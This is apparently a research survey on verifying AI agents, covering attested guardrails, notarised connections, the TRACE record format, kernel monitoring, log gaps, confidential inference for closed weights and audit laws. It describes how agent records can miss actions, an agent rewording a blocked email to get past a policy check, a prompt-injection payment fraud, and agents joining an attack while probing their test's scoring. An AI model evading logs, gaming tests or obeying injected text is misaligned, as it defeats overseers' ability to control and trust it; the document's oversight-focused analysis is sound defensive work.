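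Frequent retesting is affordable if the test is small. At the speeds and prices that Schnabl and colleagues report, a round of 3,000 trials using 500 tokens each would take about nine days and $87 in the CPU enclave, or about two hours and $1.80 on an ordinary GPU. A realistic agent test with a larger model and many tool calls would cost much more. Even a few hours' delay could be a problem when an operator needs to fix a serious flaw immediately. Verifiers could accept the fixed version for a short period while the new test runs, if the public log clearly marks it as untested.

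Some changes leave every hash the same. The bank might start accepting a new kind of payment instruction, or the assistant might save a misleading note. Attackers also invent techniques that earlier tests didn't include. A verifier should therefore check the test's date as well as the hashes, and set a limit on how old a result it will accept.

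## Records of what an agent did

The invoice firm can't learn what its assistant did on a particular afternoon from a test score, even a recent one for the exact version in use. Suppose the firm finds on Wednesday that the assistant paid 4,800 euros to an unfamiliar account the day before. It will want to know which email prompted the payment, what the language model replied, whether the guardrail checked the order and whether a person approved it. The firm can't get these answers from the launch measurement, because it doesn't cover the emails, saved notes and tool replies that the payment depended on.

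The evidence therefore has to come from the run itself. Several designs produce signed records of an agent's actions. They differ in who signs and how much of the action the signer could observe.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes how an operator can prove that a public guardrail checks every reply while keeping the agent private. A public program, the wrapper, contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent as a secret input. The measurement is the same whichever agent the operator loads, so it reveals nothing about the agent.

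For each message x from a user, the proof works as follows:

1. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response r.
2. The wrapper computes d = H(x, r) and asks the enclave's attestation service to sign it.
3. The service signs a document containing d and the wrapper's measurement m.
4. The user recomputes d from the message and the response, compares m with the measurement of the public source code, and checks the signature against Amazon's certificate.

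The operator cannot attach the document to a different response, because the wrapper computes the hash itself with code that anyone can read. The hash as described contains no nonce, so an operator could answer a repeated question with an old response and its old document. A user can prevent this by adding a random number to each question.

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, as a Telegram bot. Besides the ten trials with altered guardrail code, the researchers changed one byte of the signed document in 100 trials and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time. These tests show that the software checks hashes and signatures correctly, but not how well the enclave resists attack.

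Running in the enclave made guardrail checks and responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating a signed document added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server in the comparison, mostly because the enclave needs a larger machine to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. Over a 30-day month, that comes to about $138 instead of $7.50, a difference that would matter more to a hobbyist running a bot than to a business.

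The design relies on outside model services, which limits what the proof shows. The agent used GPT-5.1, and the guardrail used Llama Guard 3, which the wrapper reached through a company called OpenRouter. The proof shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from an outside service and acted on it, but not which model produced the verdict. If the service had substituted a weaker model, the proof would still have been valid. The wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right company, but the verifier still has to trust that company. Llama Guard 3 has only 8 billion parameters, so an operator could remove this dependence for the guardrail by running the model on a confidential GPU.

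Even the genuine Llama Guard 3 is a weak filter. Besides catching only 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), it often raised false alarms, and only 59% of what it flagged was actually unsafe (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. Because guardrails make errors, the paper warns against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

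If the private agent can run commands in the enclave, it might also switch off the wrapper's guardrail after the measurement. The paper suggests letting operators load only prompts and other text that the enclave cannot execute. This would work as long as the public wrapper doesn't give the agent a tool for running arbitrary commands.

### Notarised web connections

An operator that runs its agent on an ordinary server has no enclave to sign the model's reply. A saved copy of the web exchange is poor evidence, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys. The operator could forge any reply and encrypt it as if the model's server had sent it.

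In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) use "web proofs", which are notarised transcripts of TLS connections, to record what an agent did. They treat the host that runs the agent as the attacker and assume that outside services behave as specified. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

In a web proof, a third party called a notary helps the client set up and run its connection to a server. They do this through a joint computation that neither can complete alone, but only the client can read the messages. To the server, this is an ordinary TLS connection, so it needs no new software. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript without learning its contents or which server sent it. The client can then reveal parts of the transcript to a verifier and hide others, such as the secret key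 it uses to pay for the model.

The verifier also needs to know what the agent should have sent. Grigor and colleagues put this in an agent identity document, which lists each model and tool, its web address, hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies, and the method of proof. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so changing the model or the prompt template changes the identity.

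An agent's components can use different methods of proof, but the combined proof is secure only against attackers that every method can resist. For example, if a trading agent uses a TEE to prove its price data, an attacker who extracts the TEE's key can falsify the prices, and the agent will make a bad trade whose proof is still valid.

The invoice assistant's operator could use a web proof to show the firm's accountant that the bank confirmed a payment. The operator could also prove that a reply came from the model owner's web address, but not which weights produced it. A notary that colluded with the operator could help forge a transcript. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's role among several organizations or running the notary in a TEE. Using a TEE made a 32-message session take about 12% longer.

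A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. The first notarised call took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold. This holds for a whole 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, which took 136 seconds, while 32 direct calls at 1.8 seconds each would take about 58. By the 32nd message, however, four of the five models tested took more than three times as long as a direct call, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long. Replacing old messages with a summary would reduce the slowdown. The researchers' notary also limited each session to 64 kilobytes in each direction, which a scanned invoice could easily exceed.

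A faster option is a TEE proxy, a program in a TEE that forwards each request to the outside service and signs what passes through it. It added at most 18% to the time of a call. But the proxy handles the messages unencrypted, so anyone who can read the TEE's memory can read prompts and secret keys. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for public data.

VeriTrade, a trading agent, fetches prices and prediction-market data through a TEE proxy, gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 over a notarised connection, and submits the proofs with each trade. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matter to an agent that trades only periodically.

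The proofs do not stop VeriTrade's host from choosing which decisions to submit. Suppose the model recommends buying a certain asset 20% of the time. A host that asks ten times has about an 89% chance of getting at least one recommendation to buy, and can discard the other answers. The trade would then have a genuine proof, although the host had in effect chosen it. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that the scheme does not guarantee freshness, so the host could submit an old decision as a new one.

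### TRACE and its record format

A firm with several agents might receive a different kind of proof from each. Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification that defines a common format for these records. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE.

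The project's page on the public index of Python packages, PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), includes a sample record for a payments agent:

| Part of the record | Content of the sample | What the reader relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A payments agent's name | Whoever issues names to the operator's software |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | Whoever supplied the hash |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP, with a launch measurement | The chip's signed report |
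| Policy | A hash of the rules and the word "enforce" | The measured software that applies the rules |
| Data | The label "confidential" | Whoever chose the label |
| Tool calls | A hash of the transcript and a count of three | The software that kept the transcript |
| Build | SLSA level 2 and a hash | The build service |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | The verifier |
| Public log | A link to an entry in TRACE's registry | The log's keeper and anyone who monitors it |

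TRACE mostly reuses existing standards, so verifiers can use existing tools. The record is an Entity Attestation Token, the IETF's standard format for claims about a device or program. TRACE takes build records from SLSA and logging from SCITT, and uses an IETF draft format for the verifier's verdict. The agent's name follows SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software services.

According to PyPI, anyone can verify each field without contacting the issuer. But to use a hash, a verifier also needs the data it was computed from. From the sample alone, a reader would learn that the agent made three tool calls, but not whether one of them was a payment of 4,800 euros. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for this detail, including messages, tool calls and system events, which could complement a short record like TRACE's.

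The model field is harder to verify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a closed model, so an operator that uses it through Anthropic's service cannot hash its weights. The AMD report in the same record would cover the operator's own virtual machine, not the machines that run Claude. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows how one signed record can mix hardware-attested facts with unattested statements, and a reader who sees a valid signature may trust both equally.

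Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of TRACE. The specification is still a draft, and the project warns that it may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. Its library had nearly 135,000 downloads in about ten weeks, but automated systems can download a package many times, and download counts don't measure security. The project's governance is also unsettled. The Linux Foundation's statement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mention of the coalition.

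### Checking actions against permissions

A record is more useful if a verifier can compare it with what the agent had permission to do. Sokolov proposes a verdict with two parts. The verifier uses the agent's signed action record to judge whether someone with the right authority approved the action, and the result is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The verifier also uses the hardware report to judge whether the platform was in the expected state, and that result is attested, contested or expired.

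A verdict of "authorised, contested" on the 4,800-euro payment would mean that the log showed a valid approval but the machine was running something other than the approved assistant, so the firm should doubt the approval too. Sokolov's experiment on an emulated chip used a made-up action record that was always authorised, so it tested only three of the nine possible verdicts.

Sokolov compares the action record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and the hardware report to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals. The comparison overstates what the hardware report shows, because a flight recorder takes readings from the aircraft's sensors, while the chip signs whatever hash of the action the agent's software gives it.

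Li and colleagues built AEGIS to put behavioral attestation into practice on supercomputing clusters. It monitors an agent's actions directly. Each agent runs as a job under Slurm, the software that schedules work on the cluster. A signed profile tied to the job number sets the agent's limits, including how much data it may send. A probe in the kernel, the core of the operating system, monitors six types of system call, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file, connect to a network address or start another program. Every second, AEGIS signs a summary of what the probe recorded and sends it to a central verifier. If the agent has broken its limits, the verifier can have the job slowed, suspended or stopped.

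Li and colleagues hijacked agents in four ways, with three trials of each. AEGIS detected all 12 attacks, typically after half a second. By then the agents had sent out 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Even 50 bytes can hold an international bank account number, which has at most 34 characters. An agent could leak a password or send a payment before AEGIS reacted, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't prevent the first step of an attack.

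The central verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time. The probe added more overhead in a stress test, where programs that only opened or read files took 24% to 28% longer. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 failed attacks, this is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%.

AEGIS is designed to help a cluster's administrators, who control the probe, the verifier and the signing keys, so it offers little to an outsider who distrusts them. Sokolov's design checks the operator's platform but relies on the agent software to record each action accurately. Public verification would need a recorder that observes actions from outside the agent, as AEGIS does, and a hardware report that covers the recorder's code.

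### What a signed record leaves out

A signed record can be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. Many logs link their entries in a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

In a hash chain, each event is published with a hash computed from that event and the previous hash. If an operator deletes the second of three events, the third hash no longer matches, but deleting the third event leaves a valid chain of two. Publishing the latest hash in a transparency log would expose that deletion, but it would not reveal an event that nobody recorded.

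Veridic's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) includes a check that the sequence of records is complete. If the records are numbered 1, 2 and 4, the verifier knows that one is missing. In an Internet-Draft by Emirdag, a party independent of the operator keeps the chain of records, so the operator cannot quietly rewrite it. Neither measure reveals an action that never received a number and never reached the independent party.

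Such gaps often have innocent causes. Khare's *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* explains that recording may start after the session does, the agent may start another program that the recorder doesn't capture, or a network request may bypass the proxy that logs requests. The resulting timeline still has a beginning and an end, so it looks complete. Khare develops a tool for recording agents and noticed the problem while discussing the tool with others.

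*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a gap in a log can mislead an auditor. An agent tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working normally or trying to get around the policy.

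A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If payments above 500 euros need a person's approval but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't determine whether the 4,800-euro payment broke the rule, even if the log includes every payment. Nian and colleagues propose measuring how much of an agent's activity a log covers, but they concede that their measure can't distinguish a step that didn't happen from one that wasn't recorded.

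Nian and colleagues also report a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner examined the code without running it and flagged 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. Scanners raise false alarms, and only 134 of the findings were in the highest confidence category. The researchers argue that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may be able to alter the log. But the scan did not measure logging, and an agent's security does not show whether it keeps a complete log.

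A recorder can be sure of capturing every action only if the agent has no way to act without it. The designs differ in how close they come to this:

| Design | Where it records | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Web proofs | On each notarised connection | Any connection the host makes without the notary |
| TRACE's reference software | Where the agent calls tools through the Model Context Protocol | Actions that don't use that protocol |
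| Pre-execution firewall | Between the model's decision to call a tool and the tool itself | Code that acts without calling a tool |
| *Proof-of-Guardrail* | In a wrapper around the whole agent | An agent that breaks out of the wrapper, or a second copy elsewhere |
| AEGIS | In the operating system's kernel | Actions through system calls it doesn't watch, or on other machines |

Nian and colleagues use the firewall in the table to show that recording need not be slow. This firewall is also called Aegis but is separate from the system for supercomputers. It checks each tool call before the call runs and adds the decision to a signed hash chain. This typically takes 8.3 milliseconds. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 legitimate calls.

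The operator can close most of the remaining gaps for payments by giving the bank credential only to the recorder. If the firm's key server releases the credential only to a measured recorder, neither the agent nor a second copy of it on another machine can pay anyone without going through the recorder. This fails if the operator has kept another copy of the credential, so the firm should issue a new one when it sets up the system. It also covers only actions that need the credential. The agent could still leak emails without a record unless all its network traffic also passed through the recorder.

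The firm can also check the log against its bank statement. If the statement shows a payment of 4,800 euros that isn't in the log, the log is incomplete. The same check works for sent emails if the mail service keeps its own copies. It doesn't work well for information the agent only read, because another company may have no record of that. Members of the public can't check payments this way because they can't see the firm's bank statement.

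## Closed models and proprietary components

The firm could not inspect the language model that proposed the invoice assistant's payments, even with a complete record of them, because the model's owner keeps the weights secret. Other parts of the assistant are closed too. How much this matters depends on which part is closed and on whether the claim is about identity, execution, a tested property or security.

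### What each closed part blocks

| Closed part | What its secrecy blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Execution: recomputing a reply. Security: searching the weights for weaknesses | Identity: checking a commitment for changes. Execution: a zero-knowledge proof. Property: an attested test score |
| Training data | Property: claims about what the model learned from. Security: looking for planted examples | Identity, execution, and test scores on new questions |
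| System prompt | Security: reading the instructions for dangerous exceptions | Identity and execution, if the attestation covers the prompt's hash; attested tests that include the prompt |
| Guardrail classifier | Security: studying what it lets through | Identity, execution and attested test scores |
| Processor and GPU firmware | An independent check of the code behind every hardware report, whichever claim the report supports | Execution claims with a zero-knowledge proof, which is valid whatever hardware produced it |
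| Cloud hypervisor | All four, if the hypervisor isolates and measures the agent, as on Amazon's Nitro | All four, if the TEE treats the hypervisor as hostile |
| Outside tools | Identity and property claims about the tool; how it computed its reply | Execution: a notarised connection can show what the tool replied |

A hash of the system prompt is useful, but it doesn't reveal what the prompt says. Suppose the prompt contains the line "Treat requests from the finance director's address as already approved." The operator can prove that every customer gets the same prompt and that it hasn't changed since March, but outsiders still wouldn't know about the exception, which an attacker could exploit by forging the director's address.

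Secret training data makes test scores harder to interpret, because outsiders have only the model owner's word for whether the auditor's test emails were in it. Publishing the data would settle that question but would not rule out a backdoor, because a poisoned example can look like ordinary text and nobody can read all of a large model's training data.

Firmware is a deeper problem because hardware evidence about every other part depends on it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using TEEs for such monitoring. AMD published source code for some of its TEE firmware in 2023, but reading it doesn't show whether the factory built the chip as designed.

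The public usually relies on someone else's review of the cloud provider. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, acknowledges that outsiders can find it difficult to verify limits on what a provider's staff can access. For Amazon's Nitro, a third party checked these limits.

### Why owners keep them closed

Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, so a competitor that stole them could offer the same model without paying to train it. The file's size gives some protection. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, and a thief limited to one megabyte per second would need about 11.6 days to copy it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions tighter limits on outgoing data as a possible extra safeguard.

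Owners also worry that others would misuse the weights. Anyone who has them can train the model further to remove its refusals, and the owner cannot recall a published file. This is a serious concern if the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommends protecting models with dangerous capabilities at security levels designed to resist attackers up to the most capable states.

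Secrecy can also slow an attacker down. With a copy of the guardrail classifier, an attacker can try millions of emails on a private computer, whereas testing a closed one means sending queries that the operator might notice. Bicakci gives a similar reason for hiding a grant agency's scoring rules from applicants. The law also prevents some owners from publishing everything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information.

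These reasons are strong for the weights of the most capable models and much weaker for a system prompt. Users often get models to repeat their system prompts, so an operator shouldn't rely on a prompt staying secret. Cryptographers have advised since the nineteenth century that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. Guardrails fall in between, because no known classifier would withstand unlimited private testing.

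Secrecy can also hide careless engineering, or a change that saves the company money at its customers' expense, though owners are less likely to mention these benefits. Outsiders can't tell an owner's motive from a refusal to disclose.

### The disclosure dilemma

The case against public verification of closed models is a short argument:

1. To verify a claim about a component, the public must inspect the component.
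2. To let the public inspect it, the owner must disclose it.
3. The owner refuses to disclose it.
4. Therefore the public cannot verify the claim.

The first premise is false for several kinds of claim. A commitment shows that weights have not changed, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that they produced a given reply, although such proofs are still slow. Outsiders can also disprove a claim using only a system's output. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), users noticed in 2020 that Twitter's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later verified this. But the users could not have proved the tool fair this way, because they would have had to try every photo.

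Inspection also reveals less than the first premise suggests. Nobody knows how to work out from a large model's weights how it will respond to every possible email. Publishing the weights would help researchers find counterexamples to the claim that no email can mislead the model, but would not let them verify the claim. The dilemma is therefore mistaken about secrecy, which is not the only obstacle to verification.

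The second premise is mistaken because an owner can withhold weights from the public without withholding them from everyone. The owner can send encrypted weights to a test program in a TEE, or let an auditor examine them under a duty of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried such a mutually protected evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Such evaluations have so far covered only small systems that are not in production. These arrangements require trust in a chip maker or an auditor instead of the owner, so the public can check less for itself than it could with full disclosure.

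Whether the third premise holds depends on the component. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps but not the model's weights. Other developers publish weights but not training data. Operators could publish much of their agent code without revealing any part of the model. Laws can also override a refusal to disclose, though those enacted so far mainly require disclosure to auditors and officials rather than to the public.

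The argument still holds for claims about what hidden material means. A program in a TEE can check that a secret prompt doesn't contain a particular sentence and sign the result, but it can't reliably check that the prompt contains no instruction that would harm the customer, because that takes judgement. To verify that claim, the public needs either the prompt's text or a reader it trusts.

### Confidential inference for closed weights

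Confidential inference means running a model so that the machine's host can't read the weights or the user's data. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights stay encrypted in storage. A small program called a loader runs in a TEE and uses attestation to get the decryption key from a key server, as the invoice assistant does. It then decrypts the weights and the user's request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

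The paper explains that anyone with the loader's program file could reverse-engineer it, so the owner has to keep the weights and all details of the model's architecture out of it. Because the loader contains no secrets, its source code can be public while the model stays closed. The paper recommends a reproducible build. Where that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or use a version that an independent project has built and checked.

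The loader is generic, so one version can run many models. This keeps it stable enough to audit, but it also means that its measurement identifies the loader and not the model. To learn whether the same weights answered on Monday and Tuesday, the invoice firm would need the loader to include a hash of the weights in its signed report.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's own version, which requires more trust from outsiders than the general design. Most of the server's software runs outside the protected part, where Anthropic can change it often. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. An outsider who had checked every line of the loader would still have to trust this internal review of the programs that do the model's arithmetic.

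Anthropic also relied on its computing providers for physical security and a sound hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. A separate server decrypts each request before the loader receives it, and the post doesn't describe how Anthropic would secure that server. The company called the work early research and did not announce a product.

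The key server releases decryption keys only to programs on an approved list. If the server belongs to the model's owner, the owner can change that list, and an attacker may be able to as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over an owner's administrator account at the cloud provider, edits one access policy and decrypts the weights without breaking any TEE. Anthropic said that it was exploring key servers run by independent parties. This could help the public if such a party published its approval rules and the source code of every program it approved, since unapproved code could not read the data.

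Some companies already sell confidential inference for closed models. The model developer Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs in a confidential virtual machine. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence. A customer whose machine has an Intel processor therefore relies on Intel both to make the chip and to check the evidence it produces. Cohere's *Security Model* lists remaining risks, including side channels, invasive physical attacks and what an observer can learn from the timing and size of messages.

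### Weight custody on the customer's machines

An owner can also let a customer run closed weights on the customer's own machines. The customer's data then stays on premises, while the owner tries to prevent the customer from copying the weights. Nvidia has published a reference architecture for this arrangement.

A Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a file that sets the conditions for unlocking a model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes it as an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign it.

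Before releasing the model's key, the service checks a fresh attestation report from the customer's machine against the manifest. It then encrypts the key to a public key in that report, so an attacker who relays the report can't decrypt the model's key. The machine must renew its permission regularly or stop serving the model and erase the key.

In a September 2026 demonstration, the service released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The software produced synthetic attestation evidence for both requests, so the demonstration tested the decision rule without any TEE or model weights. The reference software passed 91 of the project's own test cases, none of which covered cryptographic checks of GPU evidence.

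If the invoice firm ran its model this way, it could compare the manifest with what its machine had loaded and would notice if the owner supplied different weights. The public would learn this only if somebody published the manifest and the machine's reports.

This arrangement gives the customer physical access to the hardware, so the model's owner, rather than the customer, has to worry about memory interposers and extracted keys. An owner with very valuable weights might therefore offer them only to customers whose machines are in an independently guarded data centre.

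### Why open weights don't identify a remote model

When a model's weights are open, anyone can download them, compute their hash and test the model. But the hash identifies only the copy on the tester's computer, so the tester can't use it to detect whether a hosting company that claims to serve the model is running a different one.

The firm needs one of two things to connect the two: an attestation report that includes the weights' hash, or the complete inputs so that it can recompute some answers. Gloria Z describes a similar gap for an agent that runs in a TEE but sends the user's data outside the TEE's protection when it calls Claude through Anthropic's interface.

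The firm could avoid this problem by running the open model itself. But it would then be the operator, and its suppliers and customers would have to take its word for what it had loaded.

A model that is easier to verify can also be easier to attack. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers compromised the open-weight Nemotron model far more often than the closed Gemini model. Comparing two models isn't enough to establish that open weights cause weakness. But a firm that chose Nemotron only because it could check the hash would have good evidence of which model it was running, even though attackers could usually hijack that model.

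### Auditors with privileged access

When owners refuse public disclosure, the remaining option is usually an auditor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. An auditor with the weights can search for attacks more efficiently or retrain the model to expose hidden abilities. Documents about the model's training and deployment can show the auditor where to look.

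Brundage and colleagues extend this idea from models to whole companies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and their dates for the two highest levels assumed large investments soon after publication.

| Level | Time and cost | Auditor's access | What it could miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
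|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Hidden systems, and gaps between documents and practice | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
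| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment or collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they check more for themselves, including whether the model they examined is the one in service, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption is a serious limitation when the public wants an audit because it distrusts the company. AAL-4 is meant to rule out deliberate deception and would use hardware attestation and open-source cryptographic tools.

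Many contributors to the paper work for organizations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that making payment independent of the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again. It calls for payment models that remove this dependence, and recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

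Audit conclusions go out of date just as test scores do, so the paper proposes certificates that lapse automatically after important changes. Outsiders could help enforce this if the auditor's statement included the commitment for the weights the auditor had examined, because anyone could see when the company published a new commitment.

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much outsiders depend on an investigator's access. OpenAI and two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published reports in August. METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored.

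To reach these conclusions, METR must have relied heavily on records from OpenAI's own systems, including evidence of the agents' reasoning. Readers without those records couldn't repeat the count or judge the motive. They also couldn't confirm that the records were complete, since even an honest investigator can analyse only what it receives or knows to ask for.

### What audit laws and pledges let the public check

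Illinois, California and New York all impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it requires a yearly audit of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

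The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

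Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they obtain an unredacted report or the auditor's working papers, they don't have to release either under the state's freedom of information law.

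The public will therefore be able to check whether an audit took place, who signed it and which failures the company admits, but not repeat the auditor's work. The audit covers compliance with the law's duties, which centre on risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It wouldn't normally examine whether the invoice assistant could be tricked into paying 4,800 euros. The assistant's operator would probably be too small for the law to apply, and it also hasn't trained a model.

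California has so far set rules for AI auditors but has not created a general duty to hire one. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for outside organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. MLex (2026) describes the bills as infrastructure for future audit requirements.

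SB 813, as analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026, before the final amendments, would create a commission to write one set of standards for testing compliance with state law and another for recognizing systems that substantially exceed it. The commission would publish its standards, so outsiders could judge how demanding they were, but a company would not be liable merely for failing to meet one. Under an earlier version of AB 1405, the registry's rules covered only audits that another state law required. Together, the two laws should help the public check an auditor's credentials and methods, but they don't provide evidence about any particular model.

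Federal commitments are weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026). On its own, each measure lets outsiders verify at most that the company has adopted it.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organizations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI (2026). An evaluator who works inside a company can see changes that a yearly audit would miss. How much the public gains depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them.

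Anthropic had already proposed terms for independent evaluators in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee quotes. Evaluators would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, then publish a review. They could not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or size, but would otherwise be largely free to criticize the company. The review would also assess whether the company's redactions were appropriate and how important they were, so it could warn readers if the public report left out something that mattered.

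## Why correct execution is not security, and what can be proved anyway

Publishing every part of the invoice assistant would not settle whether an email can make it pay a thief, because this can happen while the system runs exactly as designed.

### A theft with valid proofs

Suppose the operator supplies every kind of evidence available. An email arrives with hidden text saying that a supplier has changed banks. The model orders a payment of 4,800 euros to the new account, the guardrail misses the trick, and the bank pays. The firm then checks the evidence:

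| Evidence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Matches | The email changed no program file |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the model's reply | Valid | The committed weights did produce this order from this input |
| Signed guardrail record | Valid | The guardrail ran, and misjudged the email |
| Action log | Complete | The recorder saw the payment |
| Notarised reply from the bank | Genuine | The bank did pay |

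In the notation r = f(x, s), the attacker's text is part of x, and r is the correct output for that x.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces prompt injection to the way agents join the user's instructions and untrusted text into a single sequence of tokens. No known method reliably makes a model obey one part of the sequence and treat the rest only as information. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that exploits websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equivalent mechanism.

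The evidence shows the firm that nobody swapped the model or switched off the guardrail, but it doesn't rule out fraud by the operator. An operator who knew which phrasing fooled the model could send the email from an anonymous address and collect the money, and every proof would still verify.

### No agreed specification of safe behaviour

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. For a program that sorts a list, the statement is that the output has the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has written a comparable statement for an assistant that acts on ordinary language.

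An agent might be given the rule "act on genuine requests and ignore fraudulent ones". A supplier that has changed banks might write "Please use our new account from today", and a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could send the same message. No function of the email alone can treat both correctly, so the specification would have to refer to facts outside the computer, such as who was typing.

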